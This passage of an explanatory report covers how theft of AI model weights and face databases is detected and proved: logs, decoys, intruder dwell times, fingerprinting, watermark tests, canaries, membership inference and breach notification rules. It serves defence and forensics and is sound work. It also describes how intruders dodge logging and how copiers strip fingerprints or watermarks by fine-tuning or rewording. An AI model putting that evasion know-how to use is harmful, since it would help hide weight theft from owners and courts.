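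The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further, banning the company from using face recognition for security for five years and requiring it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC had accused Rite Aid of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters.

These orders remove part of the reward for collecting faces improperly, since a company can't keep the model after giving up the pictures. They also deal with the risk that the weights reveal people in the training data. But they bind only the companies involved and those acting with them, and don't affect a copy that a thief already has.

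## How is a theft noticed and proved?

Because a thief takes only a copy, the owner has to catch the copying as it happens or recognise the copy later in someone else's hands. Server records can show that an account read a file, but not what happened to the data afterwards. The owner can test a suspect model to find out where it came from, but such tests seldom show who took it.

### Logs, alerts and decoys

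An access log records which account opened which file, when, from which machine and how much it read. Monitoring software compares new entries with the account's usual behaviour. It might raise an alert if an account that normally loads one checkpoint a day starts copying all of them to outside storage. The software can't be too sensitive, though, because staff have to check the alerts. If a company's systems read files a million times a day and 0.1 percent of reads trigger an alert, staff have 1,000 to check each day.

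An intruder with a valid password or key can look like a normal user, which is why Uber's alerts did not go off during the Fireworks breach. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident investigators, found that intruders who stay for at least a year often prefer real credentials and built-in tools to their own malware, because this makes them look like administrators. Some bypass a virtual machine's logs by copying its entire disk from the software that hosts it.

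Decoys have no legitimate use, so even a valid account looks suspicious when it uses one. A settings file might contain a cloud key that grants no access but triggers an alert when someone tries it, or a worthless file might have a name that suggests finished weights. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files are decoys. An intruder who opens 200 files at random has an 89 percent chance of opening at least one decoy, but one who opens only ten has a chance of about 10 percent. Decoys therefore work better against someone exploring the network than against an insider who knows which file to take. Backup software also opens decoys, and if the defender sets the alarm to ignore it, an intruder using the backup account can read them without triggering an alert.

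### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who gain access by taking jobs at the companies they target. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases. They heard from the attackers in 14 percent and from other outsiders in 34 percent.

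A thief can compress a model and send it out in a day and a half, so discovering the intrusion after two weeks is too late to stop the theft. In 122 days, the thief could send an uncompressed trillion-weight model five times, even at 1 megabyte per second. The real delays are probably longer, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody discovered, and a spy has no reason to reveal one by demanding a ransom.

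Evidence may also be lost when a theft is discovered late. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, but intrusions involving one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, so the logs showing how they began had usually been deleted. Other intruders erase the logs. Mandiant advises sending logs to separate storage immediately and raising an alarm if they stop arriving. A company that cannot show what an intruder took may have to announce the worst case.

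### Recognising a copied model

A model fingerprint is a trait that a model shares with its copies but not with independent models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides fingerprinting methods into white-box and black-box.

The black-box approach has worked in practice. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V released it without crediting the Chinese model it derived from. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsiders exposed the link by comparing the models' answers, and that the developers then withdrew Llama3-V. The Chinese model's developers pointed out that both models could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips and made the same mistakes, although the training data for that skill was unpublished.

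Some fingerprints in the weights date from before training. Developers start with random weights, and Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that these already make a model predict certain tokens more often than others. Given random text, one untrained model most often predicted token 23,062, while another with the same design but different random weights most often predicted token 20,694. Traces of the starting weights last through training, so the researchers could tell apart two models that differed only in those weights. This method should identify copied weights but not a distilled model, which starts from its own random weights.

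Similar weights can also lead to a dispute that outsiders cannot settle. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared the distribution of attention weights, which control how a model relates words to one another, across many models. Most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, but Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B were far more alike. Huawei's laboratory replied that it had developed Pangu independently and had not built it by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The method recognised several models with a known common origin, which supports the accusation of copying, but the usual range of correlations does not show how often unrelated models would fall outside it.

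*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) also measures the suspect's similarity to unrelated control models that do the same job. The result supports the owner's claim only if the suspect resembles the owner's model significantly more than it resembles the controls. Tests that rely only on models' answers still make many errors. The test in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which compares how often models give each possible one-token answer, wrongly matches 7.3 percent of unrelated models and misses 7.3 percent of related ones. It also placed a known descendant of Llama closer to Qwen, because heavy post-training had hidden the model's origin.

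An owner can instead plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that planted fingerprints survived compression and, in most models, fine-tuning. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) detected its fingerprint in all 57 tests on modified copies and in none of three clean models. Three is a very small sample, since a test that wrongly matched half of all clean models would still match none of the three one time in eight. A thief may also try to hide the fingerprint. Nasery and colleagues found that a determined host could completely defeat eight of ten published schemes, including one designed to survive merging, which combines the weights of several models.

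### A watermark test with numbers

A watermark in a model's answers can reveal distillation, which means training a student model on those answers without having the original's weights. In a common design, a secret key and the last few words determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red" at each step, and the model slightly favours green ones. A student trained on enough of these answers picks up the same slight preference.

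Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, set out a test for this:

1. The null hypothesis is that the student's output has nothing to do with the owner's key.
2. The owner gives the student n different openings and records the share g of next tokens that are green under the key. If the null hypothesis is true, this share should be close to γ, the green part of the vocabulary.
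3. The owner calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of so many green tokens if the null hypothesis is true:

p = e^(−2n(g − γ)²).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student picks green 52 percent of the time over 10,000 openings. Then p = e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = e^(−8), or about 0.0003. With only 1,000 openings, the same 52 percent gives p = 0.45, which is no evidence.

A p-value of 0.0003 means that at most 3 in 10,000 unconnected models would look this suspicious. It does not mean that the developer has a 0.03 percent chance of being innocent. If the owner tests 100 unconnected models, the chance that at least one looks this suspicious is up to about 3 percent.

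Stronger watermarks are easier to detect but make answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduced this loss of quality by favouring the green tokens that a student would most readily learn. For the same accuracy on school mathematics problems, the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.01. Even at 0.01, one innocent model in 100 could produce such a result.

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026 to comply with EU rules on labelling AI-generated text, and other large providers are adding their own watermarks. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a key settles choices between words that would do equally well, without favouring any word overall. The mark is sparse in code and factual answers, where few words would be correct, so it may be weak in the coding data that distillers want. Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable in six older models if a customer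 changes certain default settings.

### What survives distillation and further training?

In *Watermark Basins*, a 2026 Meta study, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's watermark carries over to a student trained on its output. They worked out how a small, clean model's weights would have to change for it to write like the suspect model. They compared that change with the changes needed to imitate the teacher under its real watermark key and under each of 999 decoy keys, after removing whatever ordinary models have in common. If the real key gives the closest match of the 1,000, the p-value is 1/1,000. The decoys make the false positive rate sound, because an innocent model is no more likely to match the real key best than any one of the decoys.

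The method caught 79 percent of 1,200 distilled models at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent with the easiest watermark setting, and 45 percent with the hardest. An earlier test caught 29 and 1.3 percent. What the copier does next matters a great deal, as these results for the easiest setting show:

| Treatment after distillation | Students detected at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
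| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 100% |
| A tenth of the weights removed | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 3% |

The last figure is no better than chance. But a test that used the student's weights and the original training answers still detected 92 percent of those students. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which the owner feeds each training answer to the student and checks whether its most probable next tokens follow the watermark. An owner who had kept the answers sent to suspicious accounts could try this if a court ordered the student's developer to hand over the weights.

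A copier can also reword the answers before training on them, which can remove word-level marks, according to *Asking Back* (2026). It proposes marking the teacher's behaviour instead, for example by having it sometimes end with a follow-up question, though many chatbots that copied nothing do that too. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) plants a message in a tenth of the answers and finds it almost every time with only five queries, with no false alarms except for the least capable student.

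Even a reliable test shows only that the student model learned from watermarked text, not how its developer got that text. People post chatbot answers on the web, where any developer might collect them. Chang and colleagues detected nothing when at most 10 percent of the training answers carried the watermark, so a developer who picked up a small amount of such text by accident is unlikely to be wrongly accused. An accuser would still want account records like those Anthropic described to show where the text came from.

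### Marked examples and invented people

The owner of a dataset can plant a canary, a random string added only to show whether a model was trained on the data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The owner ranks all the possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the planted number is in the top k of N possibilities, the false positive rate is at most k/N. For a number in the top ten out of a billion, that is one in 100 million.

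A developer who cleans the data may delete such strings. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) therefore hides some of its marks in the choice of topics. After someone reworded the whole text, the test still ranked a marked case above an unmarked one more than 86 percent of the time. This result is enough to justify further investigation but not an accusation.

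The owner of a face database can plant false records, each with a computer-generated face, an invented name and an email address that appears nowhere else. If another company's search returns that name for that face, or if a message reaches the address, the data almost certainly came from the owner's copy. This works even if nobody trains a model on the stolen data. An owner who puts different invented people in each supplier's copy can also tell which copy leaked. Developers can mark copies of a model in the same way, and Mistral's chief executive said its leaked model carried a watermark.

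### Can membership evidence prove training?

One record is rarely enough to prove theft through membership inference, though the method seems to require no planning. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the official second stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They compared the resulting model with the officially released one, which had otherwise seen the same data. Their main test detected only 3.8 percent of the documents seen once, at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

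Dataset inference combines such weak clues across many records. With 13 pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting the collection, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. After they repeated the official post-training, 89 percent of the average effect remained. No outsider would have such a perfect comparison model, and with only the checkpoint published before post-training, the researchers needed 87 pairs.

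Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership tests cannot prove that a model was trained on particular data. The accuser has to show that the test result would be rare if the developer had left the data out, which requires knowing how the same model would behave without it. Outsiders can't train that second model, because they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training.

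The usual substitutes don't solve this. An accuser can compare old articles with ones published after the model's training ended, but the newer articles cover different events, so the model may assign them a lower probability for that reason alone. Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts is also unreliable, because the model may have learned details of the published version from other sources. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never been trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of pages about him.

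Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: random canaries, watermarked data, and long, unusual passages that the model repeats word for word from a short prompt. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial reply by limiting the expected share of mistakes among flagged records. That limit still seems to depend on a fair sample of records known to be outside the training data, which Zhang and colleagues say is missing.

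The objection applies to scores calculated afterwards on ordinary public data, but not to a test in which the owner made a random choice beforehand, as Banaei and colleagues did with their coin. Private records also avoid the Harry Potter problem, because nobody has written about them online. A hospital or licensing authority could therefore build a sound test into its data, but only before the theft.

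### False accusations

A positive membership test may identify the wrong record. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) found that standard tests fail to distinguish a record from close copies of it. The same portrait often appears in several face datasets, so a positive result for it does not show which dataset the developer used.

An accuser can also fake evidence. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant different text that makes a membership test wrongly identify the author's own work, then sue. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could create a fingerprint that many independent models happen to match, register it early and later claim those models as copies. Three existing methods were vulnerable to this. A court should therefore ask who chose the secret questions or keys, and whether they chose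 them at random.

A search for a model's closest relative always ranks something first, even if the true source is missing from the collection. Face searches have the same weakness. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that similar answers do not prove that weights were copied or a licence was broken. It recommends seeking documents or evidence from the weights, and giving the accused a way to contest the finding.

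### Copies that nobody can test

All these tests require access to the suspected copy's answers or weights. A company that sells a copied model has to let customers query it, but an intelligence service can run one for its own analysts on a closed network, where the owner can't test it.

A thief who only searches a stolen face database privately leaves even less evidence, because there is no newly trained model to check for traces. The only visible result may be a refused visa or an intelligence officer who attracts unusual attention at a border, and either could have another cause. Invented people planted in the database help reveal the theft only if the thief contacts them or shows the search results to somebody else. A counterintelligence service could add a real volunteer's face with a false job and watch how foreign border guards treat that person, but one reaction would prove little.

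### Telling regulators and the people affected

Under the EU's GDPR, an organisation must tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay, unless encryption made the stolen data unreadable. A supplier must tell its customer without undue delay. Because the 72 hours start only when the organisation becomes aware, an intrusion that goes unnoticed for four months delays the warning by that long.

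The United States has no general federal law on breach notification, but each state has its own. These laws typically cover a name combined with a driver's licence or social security number. Only some cover biometric data, and a photograph without a name usually doesn't count. Since January 2026, California has generally given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to tell affected residents.

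These laws are hard to apply to stolen weights. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so stealing a model that reveals its training photographs might count as a personal data breach. The owner would first have to work out whether the model reveals anyone, and whom.

*Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) treats identity theft as the main risk to the thousands of drivers whose data Uber lost through Fireworks. People affected by such a breach can freeze their credit files, which is free in the United States and blocks most new loans in their name. They can also ask for a new licence number and, where a service allows it, stop using a selfie to recover their accounts. In the EU, they can ask what data a company holds about them, demand that it delete what it no longer needs, complain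 to the regulator and claim compensation. In Illinois, they may be able to sue under the state's biometric privacy law (BIPA).

Someone whose safety depends on an alias has fewer choices. They can take down public photographs labelled with their real name, which makes new matches harder, but they may still have to warn their contacts, avoid certain borders or give up the alias.
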